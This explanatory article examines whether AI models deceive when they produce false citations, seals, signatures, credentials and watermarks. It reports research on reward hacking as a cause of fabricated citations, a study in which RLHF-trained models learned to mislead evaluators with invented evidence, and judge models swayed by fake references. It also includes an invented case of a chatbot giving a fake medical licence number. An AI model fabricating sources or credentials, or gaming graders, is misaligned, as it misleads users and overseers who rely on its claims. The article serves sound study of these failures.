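# When an AI Model Produces False Citations, Signatures, Seals and Credentials: Is It Deception?

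## What are marks of authority and origin?

A mark of authority or origin is a feature of a text, picture or file from which readers conventionally learn who made it, who vouches for it or what supports it. Examples include the reference after a sentence in a medical article, the signature under a contract and a university registrar's stamp on a transcript. AI models that write and draw produce marks like these because the material they learned from is full of them. Some of the marks they produce are false: the cited article does not exist, nobody signed the contract, or the registrar never saw the transcript. People disagree about whether a model that produces a false mark deceives its reader, makes a mistake, or does something that neither word fits. They disagree partly over whether deception requires an intention to mislead, and partly because the marks differ a good deal in what normally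 backs them.

### Five kinds of mark

A citation's backing is a work that exists, that a reader can find, and that contains what the citing author takes from it. Blechinger (2026), in *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication*, uses the sociologist Robert Merton's account of what references are for. Their instrumental function is to lead readers to work they may not have known, and their symbolic function is to record whose work it was. A fabricated citation, meaning a reference that identifies no existing work, fails at the first because there is nothing to look up. Blechinger finds the second harder to settle, because an invented paper often bears the name of a real scholar, who then gets a sort of credit, though for no particular work. Invented references often contain real parts. Alex Watson of the University of Mississippi, whose count Blechinger cites, examined 46 suspect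 references from spring 2023 and found only two with no real element. A citation is therefore fabricated if the work doesn't exist, however many of the parts are genuine. Citing a real article with the wrong year or page number is a different fault.

A signature should come from a person. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), which governs electronic identification and related services, defines an electronic signature as any electronic data that a signatory attaches to other data and uses to sign. A name typed at the foot of an email can therefore qualify. The signatory must be a natural person, that is, a human being, so a name that no human being used to sign falls outside the definition, even if the handwriting looks convincing. A reader may infer from a signature that a particular person accepted the text as their own or agreed to what it contains.

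Seals do for institutions roughly what signatures do for people. The European Union assigns electronic seals to legal persons, such as companies and public bodies, to secure a document's "origin and integrity", meaning that it came from that company or body and nobody has altered it since. Many people take a seal to mean more than this. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) oversees the treaty under which states certify public documents for use abroad with a certificate called an apostille. According to the HCCH's *Apostille Handbook*, an apostille confirms that the signature on a document is authentic, the capacity in which the signer acted and, where appropriate, the identity of the seal or stamp. It does not confirm the content, so an apostille on a birth certificate is no evidence that the name and date of birth are right. The handbook's list of abuses includes presenting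 an apostille as proof of a document's content and using one to make a fake degree from a "diploma mill" look legitimate.

Credentials attest something about a person, such as a degree, a professional rank or a licence to practise medicine. They are backed by the decision of a body entitled to make it, and usually by an entry in a register. The European Union calls such a register an "authentic source", meaning a repository that counts as the primary source of the information. A patient who sees a licence number under a doctor's name may assume that a medical board approved the doctor and has not withdrawn its approval. However, a credential can lose its backing without any change in its appearance.

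Finally, provenance marks are visible or hidden marks, or attached data, that indicate where a file came from or what made it. One visible example is the watermark that a picture library puts across preview copies of its photographs. The watermark is backed by the library's collection and its rights in the picture, and a viewer may infer that the photograph is the library's and that nobody has paid for this copy. A more elaborate kind is the Content Credential, a signed record of a file's history that follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record can cover when and where a camera took the picture, which tools edited it, and whether AI was involved. Like the apostille, it is evidence only of origin, and C2PA states explicitly that provenance information alone cannot show whether a picture is accurate. A missing credential doesn't prove much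 either, since adding one is optional and people can remove it. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether one should distrust media without Content Credentials.

### Appearance and checking

Some marks, such as a drawn seal or a typed name, are only images or text that anyone can produce. Examining the mark itself does not reveal whether the office or person approved it. Readers can check a mark when there is something outside the document to compare it with.

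Some marks of authority and origin can be checked against a register. Under the apostille treaty, the HCCH expects issuing authorities to keep databases of sample signatures, seals and stamps, and to record every apostille they issue, so that a recipient can ask whether a certificate is real. Similarly, readers can check citations in library catalogues and medical licence numbers in medical boards' registers.

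A mark may also rely on a cryptographic key, which lets people check it without contacting an office. The signing software computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. It then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can test whether that private key made the signature and whether the file has changed since. The European Union's requirements for an "advanced" electronic signature follow this pattern closely. The signature must identify one signatory, who creates it with data under their sole control, and any later change to the document must be detectable. A "qualified" signature also needs a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

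The five kinds of mark do not divide neatly into those that are only an appearance and those that can be checked. References and licence numbers are plain text that a model can easily produce, but a reader can check them against a register. A model can also copy the look of a mark that depends on a key. It can print a string of characters that resembles a digital signature but will fail when tested. Applications that verify Content Credentials show a badge beside files that pass, and an image model can draw such a badge into a picture. AI systems can also attach genuine marks. The C2PA standard has a field for recording that an AI system made or changed a file, so a generated picture may carry a fully accurate provenance mark.

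### How the models work

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or piece of a word. In this stage, called pre-training, which is also the longest, they run enormous quantities of text through the model and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. To write, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. It does not look anything up in this process. It produces a reference the same way it produces any other sentence, starting with a surname, then an initial, a year and a title, each piece likely to follow the ones before it.

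Developers train many image generators by adding random noise to pictures, a little at a time, until nothing recognisable remains, and teaching the model to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture to save computation. The model produces a seal the same way it produces the paper around it, not by applying a stamp.

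Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training then shapes how it answers people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. When the rewards are based on people's preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Since people cannot rate every answer, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as human raters would, and use its scores to train the first. The first model may then learn to score well while getting worse at what the scores were meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

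The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. The difference is considerable for citations, because a model by itself can draw only on its training and what the user has supplied, whereas a system with web access can search for the paper.

Hallucination is the usual word for fluent but false text from a language model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of their team, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different titles, all wrong. The chatbot could instead have abstained, by replying that it did not know or had no source. Shao (2025),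 in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, adds to the definition that the system has no intent to deceive and no awareness that would let it recognise the error. That may well be right, but it builds into the definition a claim that others want to debate. Some critics reject the word "hallucination" because it makes the software sound conscious.

### How a mark gets into an output

A false mark can arise in three ways. The user may ask for one, for example by requesting a letter with a seal at the bottom. The model may also add one unasked because of its training data. If a large share of the stadium photographs in a training set carried a library's watermark, the model will have learned the watermark as part of how stadium photographs look. Finally, the model may present a mark as support for a claim, as when a chatbot follows a piece of medical advice with a false reference.

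Marks of authority and origin differ in what the people involved know about them and in the purpose they serve. Someone who requested a seal knows where it came from, but a person who later reads the letter may not. A leftover watermark doesn't support any claim. A reference that follows a piece of advice gives the reader a reason to believe the advice, even if the reader never looks for the article.

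The three can overlap. A student who asks for five references on coral bleaching has requested marks, but expects real ones. "The user asked for it" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that the user asked for references or that the user asked for false ones, and the difference can matter a good deal. The word "hallucination" covers little of this. OpenAI's definition concerns false statements, so it fits an invented reference well and a stray watermark poorly. It hardly fits a requested seal, since the user received what they requested.

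### Lying, misleading and being wrong

Discussions of AI "lying" tend to conflate things that philosophers distinguish. On the traditional definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true. Someone who sincerely announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction is mistaken if there are none, but has not lied. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, so he has lied under this definition, even though the statement turns out to be true. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on the speaker's state of mind, which can't be determined just by checking whether the statement is true.

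Misleading someone is different from lying to them. In *Saying, commitment, and the lying–misleading distinction*, Marsili and Löhr discuss a stock example in which a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows that he died soon afterwards. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" is true, but is likely to leave her with the same false belief. The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn distinguishes lying from misleading by what the speaker is committed to. A doctor who gave the second answer could, if pressed, consistently reply that he was only talking about yesterday. Marsili and Löhr object that this is circular, because we must already know what the speaker was committed to before we can tell whether the reply is consistent. Their own proposal keeps commitment but combines it with a condition on what the speaker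 says. Commitment is useful for understanding marks because a bare reference after a claim states very little outright. Most of what a reader takes from it, that the article exists and supports the claim, has to come from what citing conventionally commits a writer to.

Some marks may not be statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if wearing a police uniform is not making a statement, then an impostor does not lie by wearing one. The impostor may still deceive people. A drawn seal seems closer to the uniform, and a licence number closer to a sentence, though neither comparison is exact. Actors and novelists do not lie when they make untruthful statements without wanting anyone to believe them. But on the traditional definition, an actor who speaks an untruthful line about dying young to make the audience believe it is true of the actor is lying.

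### Four test cases

Consider four invented cases.

In *Reference*, a user asks a chatbot whether magnesium helps older people sleep. Without searching the web, the chatbot says it does and cites an article that does not exist, giving two authors, a year, a title, the name of a real journal, and volume and page numbers. The user did not ask for a source.

In *Watermark*, a user asks an image generator for a photograph of a footballer celebrating in the rain. The generator produces a good picture with a pale grey watermark across the middle. The watermark is slightly garbled but recognisable as that of a well-known picture library, whose preview images were plentiful in the training data. The library has never held this picture, because the generator made it.

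In *Doctor*, a user with a real rash tells a chatbot to play an experienced physician and describes the rash. After getting some advice, the user asks, "Are you licensed?" The chatbot stays in the role and gives a licence number in the correct format for the user's state, but the number is not in the state medical board's register.

In *Letter*, a user asks for an image of a letter from a town housing office confirming a tenancy, "with the official seal". The model draws a round blue seal with a coat of arms and the town's name around the rim. The user knows the office never wrote the letter, and has not said who else will see it.

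## Why do models produce such marks with nothing behind them?

### Imitation

A training set full of scholarly text contains the form of a reference millions of times, so a model can easily learn the sequence of surname, initial, year, title, journal, volume and pages. Most individual references appear only a few times, and many don't appear at all. The model has to learn which surname belongs with which title separately for each article, and learning a thousand such pairings helps little with the next.

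In the invented *Reference* case, a chatbot without web access backs its advice on magnesium and sleep with an article that does not exist. Once the model has written the advice, a source is likely to come next. The reference begins with a surname, and some surnames occur often near text about magnesium or insomnia. The one the model produces probably belongs to a real researcher, so at this point the reference could still turn out to be real. The second surname may be real too. But unless those two people wrote together, the pair matches no article, and no continuation can make the reference correct.

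The remaining fields still come out plausible. The title combines stock phrases from the field, such as "older adults" and "a randomised trial". The journal is real, because there are few sleep journals and each appears thousands of times in the training data. The volume number may even match the year, since many journals publish one volume a year and a model can learn that pattern. The page numbers follow hardly any pattern, except that the last is a little higher than the first.

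In May 2025, for its paper on hallucination, OpenAI asked three chatbots without web search about Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT got the university right and the year wrong by one, but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three titles are plausible for a computer science dissertation from those years.

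OpenAI turns this into a lower bound on errors. The argument starts from an easier task than writing, which is telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If that classifier is often wrong, the model must be giving a good deal of probability to false statements, and so it will sometimes write them. In symbols,

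error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones, so the fraction is tiny when there are many plausible false statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output exceeds the threshold and how often real text does. Pre-training tends to make δ small.

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the classifier can do no better than chance on whatever the training data left out. To estimate how much was left out, the paper uses a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data are mentioned only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

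This explanation fits references less neatly than birthdays. A person has one birthday, but a question about magnesium has many acceptable sources, and a model could fall back on an article that thousands of texts cite. The explanation fits licence numbers better, because their format follows a pattern but each number is arbitrary. The bound also does not apply to every program, since one that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says it does not know makes no such errors, as OpenAI points out. So imitation can explain why a base model invents references, but not why models still invent them after later training.

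### Right-or-wrong scoring

Post-training could teach a model to say that it has no source. OpenAI argues that the usual tests push in the opposite direction. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other, so a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its average score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and abstention scores 0. Guessing is better whenever p is above zero, however slightly.

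Suppose two models take a test that asks for 100 particular references. Each can recall 60, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a one in ten chance of being right. On average, the model that always guesses gives 64 correct answers and 36 false ones, while the model that abstains when unsure gives 60 correct answers and no false ones. A leaderboard that ranks models by correct answers would place the guessing model higher.

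A penalty for errors reverses the order. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a guess scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. The 40 guesses then lose a net 32 points, so the guesser finishes with 28 points and the abstainer with 60.

Nine of the ten widely used tests that OpenAI reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for saying "I don't know." In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance may still score below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

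This argument assumes that developers train their models to do well on these tests, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. Other papers offer more direct evidence about the rewards used in training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard reward for short factual questions as one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong or uncertain one. When expressions of uncertainty also earned a one, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one set, mostly questions it would otherwise have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" directly shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

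Even so, scoring does not fully explain *Reference*. The user did not ask for a source, and the chatbot's answer would have been just as correct without one, so something must have made a reference worth adding.

### Approval without checking

Models may produce such marks because of the preferences of whoever grades their answers during training. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that human raters reward whatever looks like knowledge, and that one result is citations whose authors, journal and DOI (an article's permanent identifier) are all invented. The argument is philosophical and relies on other people's data.

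Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training for raters' approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to further train a small model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them. They approved 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more answers after the training, depending on which of two reward models was used, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With one of these reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a similar experiment with computer programs, it rose by 18.3 points.

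Wen and colleagues concluded from the evaluators' comments that the model had learned, among other things, to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. This resembles fabricating a citation, except that the evidence concerned a passage on the evaluator's screen. If evaluators could not check that in three minutes, a rater in a hurry is unlikely to look up an article.

Developers also use language models as judges, and researchers have tested whether invented references sway them. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked six models to choose the better answer in pairs, then asked again after having GPT-4 insert an invented reference into one of the answers. Judges sometimes change their choice even when they see the same pair twice, so the effect of the reference has to be compared with that background rate. ChatGPT changed its choice in 34% of cases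 after the insertion, against 9% when nothing had changed. The figures were 21% and 8% for GPT-4o, and 15% and 14% for GPT-4-Turbo, so the reference made almost no difference to GPT-4-Turbo.

These percentages count changed choices in either direction. But Ye and colleagues also read the judges' written reasons and found that the judges openly favoured answers with citations, including fake ones. Invented books and quotations had more effect than invented web addresses. GPT-4 only had to fill in a template with a random surname, initial and year to produce a book citation.

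Those six judges are all old by now. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges, seven of which only output a score, as reward models do. They tested for twelve biases, including authority bias, a preference for answers with references whether or not the answers are correct. In their example, an answer cites volume 4 of the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" for the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Across the twelve biases, they found significant effects in both kinds of judge, though some judges were much more susceptible than others. They warn that a model in training may learn to exploit such biases instead of improving its answers.

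*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test in which a language model adds one or two fake citations to the wrong answer and rewrites the right answer in a casual, hedging style. A judge that picks the wrong answer could be responding to either change.

References affect models that answer questions as well as models that judge. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. They found more hallucination whenever a citation was present, and the journal's prestige made a negligible difference.

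But AI judges do not reward every reference they are given. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added genuine references to the ends of answers, and in many cases a GPT-4o-mini judge classed them as unnecessary and lowered the score because of them. These references were only listed at the end, so the result may not hold for references that support particular sentences.

### The reward-hacking hypothesis

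If graders who don't check sources prefer answers that look sourced, an invented reference can earn as much reward as a real one. Fabricated citations would then be a case of reward hacking, since developers meant to reward supported answers but rewarded answers that looked supported. This bears on whether the citations are deceptive, because models would be producing them partly as a result of having misled graders during training. That would not be true if the citations were simply failures of memory.

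Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the hypothesis with 900 questions about works in US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works. Another 100 concerned works that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations, so a model has probably not memorised them. The last 100 concerned works that do not exist, which Naboulsi confirmed by searching four databases for similar titles, so any citation given in reply had to be invented.

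The obscure works mattered most to Naboulsi's test. A model is unlikely to recall an obscure work and cannot recall a nonexistent one, so if memory were the whole explanation, the model should behave much the same on both. Naboulsi reasoned that if reward was responsible, post-training should increase fabrication most steeply on the obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. He registered this prediction publicly before questioning any model.

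Twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training, answered all the questions. They came from three openly available models, two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2. For each model, the checkpoints were the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after training on preferences, and the final release. With four different prompts, this produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

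On the obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. The absolute figures are rough, because Naboulsi relied on an AI judge to check most citations, and about a fifth of its fabrication verdicts were wrong in a sample he reviewed by hand. The low starting rate should not be mistaken for carefulness, since OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final release.

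But fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known works as on obscure ones, so the registered prediction failed. At each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew by a factor 1.09 times as large on obscure works as on well-known ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 1.21, which includes 1, meaning no difference. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered, so the result was largely inconclusive. He added three more checkpoints, which raised the chance to 83%, and the ratio fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction.

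The timing also counts against the hypothesis. Across all questions and prompts, OLMo 2's fabrication rate was 3.3% for the base model, 34.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 49.4% after training on preferences and 48.9% in the final release. The first and largest increase came with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches by example and gives no rewards, so no reward in this training can have caused it. The people who chose the examples may well have liked answers with sources, but a model that learns to give such answers from examples is imitating them.

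Naboulsi's clearest result came from varying the prompt with the same model. One prompt contained only the question, and another also included a request for at least two academic citations in a standard format.

| Answers with a fabricated citation | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base models (12 checkpoints) | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models (12 checkpoints) | 34.2% | 73.7% |
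| Base models (15 checkpoints) | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Post-trained models (15 checkpoints) | 35.2% | 74.9% |

On the original twelve checkpoints, asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 points in the post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. With fifteen checkpoints, the difference fell to 41.5 points because of one added model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. It fabricated in 47.8% of its answers to the question alone and in 71.7% when the prompt requested citations. Naboulsi does not know why it behaves like a post-trained model. The increase in post-trained models persisted in the larger group, but the decrease did not hold for all base models.

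Requests for citations might increase fabrication only because they produce longer answers, which have more room for citations. A third prompt tested this by asking for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for length. The difference is 12.6 points in the analysis exactly as registered, so length is not the whole explanation on either figure. The registered analysis counted a citation as real if it passed an automatic database check, but when Naboulsi examined 20 such citations by hand, eight were fabricated. He had the AI judge re-examine 6,852 of the citations that had passed, and the larger figure, like the others given here, includes this correction.

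Naboulsi also tested whether a grader that can't check if cited works exist would reward this behaviour. He built a simple preference model that scores an answer on the number of its citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and journals look. He trained it on answers from Tülu 3 and tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2, where it preferred the final release to the base model 86% of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference therefore came almost entirely from the number of citations, and convincing detail added very little. No developer trained a model with this grader, so the result illustrates what a careless reward could encourage but doesn't show that any real one did.

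### "Possibly, but not proven"

That is Naboulsi's answer to the question in his title. The main reason for the caution is that ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask. Any model that has learned the form of a reference can superficially satisfy a request for two academic citations, and a compliant model will supply two whether or not it has anything to cite. A base model often ignores the request. This explanation doesn't require a reward for looking well sourced, and the prompt about length doesn't rule it out.

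Compliance might also explain the answers to the bare questions, since a question about a particular work already invites a citation. It also fits the results for the fourth prompt, which told models to admit uncertainty and not guess. Across the twelve checkpoints, the fabrication rate on obscure works was 8% with this prompt and 29% with the question alone.

The failed prediction does not rule out reward hacking in general. A grader who never checks sources would reward invented ones equally on famous and obscure topics, so a model trained by such a grader might well fabricate more on both, as these models did. But a compliant model might do so too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward. They could train two copies of a model on the same examples, reward one for any citation and the other only for citations to works that exist, and compare what each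 does when asked for a source. Naboulsi, who studied only checkpoints that others had trained, calls an intervention on the reward the natural next study.

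## How often do models invent citations, and how can the count go wrong?

Naboulsi revised his figures after finding that an automatic check had passed fabricated citations as real. Every count of invented references depends on checks like this. Published rates range from about 0.14% of the references in a set of survey papers to 98.4% of one small model's answers. Much of that difference is real, since human authors presumably choose or check most of the references in a published paper, and the rest comes from differences in how people count.

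### From a reference to a verdict

An audit first extracts each reference from a text and splits it into authors, title, journal, year and any identifier, such as a DOI. Software then searches for the title in several databases, since no single one lists everything. Titles rarely match character for character, so the software scores their similarity and accepts any match above a threshold, often 90%. Someone should then check the failed references by hand.

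Each reference falls into one of four classes: real, real with wrong details, fabricated or undecidable. A reference is undecidable if, for example, a database did not respond or the item is a thesis or blog post, which databases often omit. An audit without an undecidable class will tend to count failed searches as fabrications.

Researchers disagree about when a reference with wrong details counts as fabricated. Suppose a reference gives a real paper's title but lists authors who did not write it. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, treat this as a reference to a real paper and score the authors separately. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, counted one such reference as hallucinated because the listed authors, all prominent in the field, had not written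 the paper. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, count a reference that resembles a real paper as hallucinated if at least two key attributes, such as the title, authors, venue or page numbers, are wrong.

Wrong titles can also make citations hard to classify. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a citation that shortened the title of a real 2019 conference paper so much that their software could not find it. They classed it as an error, not an invention, because the authors and venue were right. That seems right, since a reader could still find the paper. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a harder case. A reference had the correct identifier for a well-known paper called "Self-Refine", but a longer title and an invented list of authors. The identifier would lead a reader to the real paper, but a search for the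 listed authors would find nothing. İlter counted the reference as fabricated.

### What models produce on request

In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 wrote for short literature reviews, and 18% of GPT-4's, were entirely fabricated. Both models are long out of date, but several audits from 2026 cover newer ones. In February, Xu and colleagues reported on 13 models they had asked for lists of computer science references. In March, Naser reported on ten commercial models and four academic fields (*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*). In April, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked the web links that search-enabled systems gave as sources (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). In September, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it.

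| Audit | What counted as invented | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No sufficiently similar title in the databases or on the web | 14.2% to 94.9% of references |
| Naser | Match on title, authors and year scored below 80 out of 100 | 11.4% to 56.8% of references |
| Rao and colleagues | Dead link with no archived copy | 3.0% to 13.3% of links |
| Topaz and colleagues | No indexed paper with that title | 10.2% to 98.4% of answers |

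Audits report different rates for the same model. DeepSeek-V3.1 invented 14.2% of its references according to Xu and colleagues, and 28.9% according to Naser. Naser counted references that scored below 80 as invented, and this threshold may explain much of the difference. With a threshold of 65, Naser's rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 drops to 14.0%, and the range across the ten models becomes 9.3% to 23.8%. The rate for all the references together drops from 42% to 17%. The lower figures are probably more accurate, because Naser had a model with web search check 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were genuine.

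The task also affects how often models invent citations. Xu and colleagues required a fixed number of references, so a model that could not produce enough real ones had to invent some or give fewer than requested. GPT-5 invented 50.9% of its references in that test. In Naser's audit, the number of references varied. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, gave roughly half as many as most of the others and had the lowest rate of invented references, 11.4%.

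Models do better on subjects and periods that their training data cover well. Naser's rates of invented references ranged from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. In the *GhostCite* audit, the share of invented references rose from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.8% among those dated 2025. All ten of Naser's models also invented more references when asked for recent work than for foundational work. Naser reports rates of 74.1% and 55.0%, but both are well above Naser's overall rate of 42%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

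Some models also decline to answer, which lowers their fabrication rate. The 10.2% rate in the biomedical audit is for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined in 52.1% of its responses. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%. If a user asked each model for a hundred references, Opus 4.8 would give about ten false ones and Sonnet 4.5 about thirteen, but Opus 4.8 would also give far fewer real ones.

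At the other extreme, Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of its answers. The smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references in every family that Topaz and colleagues tested in several sizes. Their task may have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference and so had no original to recover. Any real paper would still have counted as real for those passages.

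The newest models in that audit came out in May 2026, and none of the 26 models tested could search the web. The five models first released that year fabricated 35.3% of their answers and got 31.8% correct in every field, compared with 55.4% and 14.9% for all 26.

Rao and colleagues tested systems that could search the web. When a link was dead, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 10.7% of the links from two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, were invented, compared with 4.8% from eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounts for the gap, since its rate was 13.3% and OpenAI's was 3.5%. The archive lacks some real pages, so some of the links counted as invented may once have worked.

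Web search does not guarantee correct details either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for full reference entries. All three could search the web, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field.

The user in *Reference* never asked for a source. Naser also asked the same topical questions without requesting references, and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers. Naser's conclusion that fabrication is a product of the request goes too far, since Naboulsi's post-trained models often fabricated citations in reply to a bare question, though his questions concerned particular works. Naser's software also counted only citations with at least two signs of a formal reference, such as a journal name and a DOI, so it could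 have missed a passing mention of a study. But the citation in *Reference* has authors, a year, a journal and page numbers, and Naser's result suggests that unrequested citations like it are uncommon in answers to general questions.

### How 17% became 0.14%

Invented references are much rarer in published papers than in lists that models write on request, which makes them harder to count. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models did not lead to any existing work. A reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures. İlter went back to the data and withdrew the result in November.

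The errors began when İlter's software extracted references from PDFs, a process that can lose the spaces between words. Where a web address followed a DOI, the two ran together, and when the software couldn't find the combined string, it recorded the identifier as invented. Of 154 citations in the "broken link" category, 116 had extra text attached to the end of the DOI and 33 had only part of a DOI. Other "references" were apparently pieces of tables and captions. The software also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

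For the second version, İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' LaTeX source files. This gave 9,281 references from all 50 papers, up from 5,514 from 34 papers. Of these, 269 were not scholarly works or were impossible to check. The software confirmed 8,645 of the remaining 9,012 and found 41 real works with faulty identifiers. İlter reviewed the other 326 by hand, with help from an AI assistant, and judged 13 to be fabricated, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

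The first version had classed 939 citations as phantoms, but none of them was among these 13 fabrications. The new check confirmed 652 of the 939 as real works. The original figure was about 120 times too high.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which join parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites "ContrastiveMix" as a long conference paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang on retrieving information across languages. Titles like this resemble real ones, so the software had classed eight of the 13 as partial matches rather than suspected fabrications. İlter found those eight only by reading the entries.

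The new figure has its own weaknesses. No second person checked the verdicts. Also, 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, so the confidence interval, which treats each reference as independent, is probably too narrow. The rate might be quite different in another 50 papers.

### False alarms

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 14 of 10,000 references are fake, and a checker catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real references. The checker's rates here are hypothetical.

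fakes flagged = 0.95 × 14 ≈ 13

real references flagged = 0.02 × 9,986 ≈ 200

Only about 6% of the 213 flags are right. Counting every flag as a fabrication would give a rate of 2.1%, about fifteen times the true rate. If half of the 10,000 references were fake, the same checker would flag 4,750 fakes and 100 real references, so 98% of its flags would be right.

Xu and colleagues saw this contrast with a real checker. When they ran it on references that models had just generated, 392 of a sample of 400 flags were correct. When they ran it on 56,381 published papers from AI and security conferences, it flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants took about a month to check these, and found that 1,301 were real, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid references, 136 were real works with wrong details, and nobody could trace the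 other 603.

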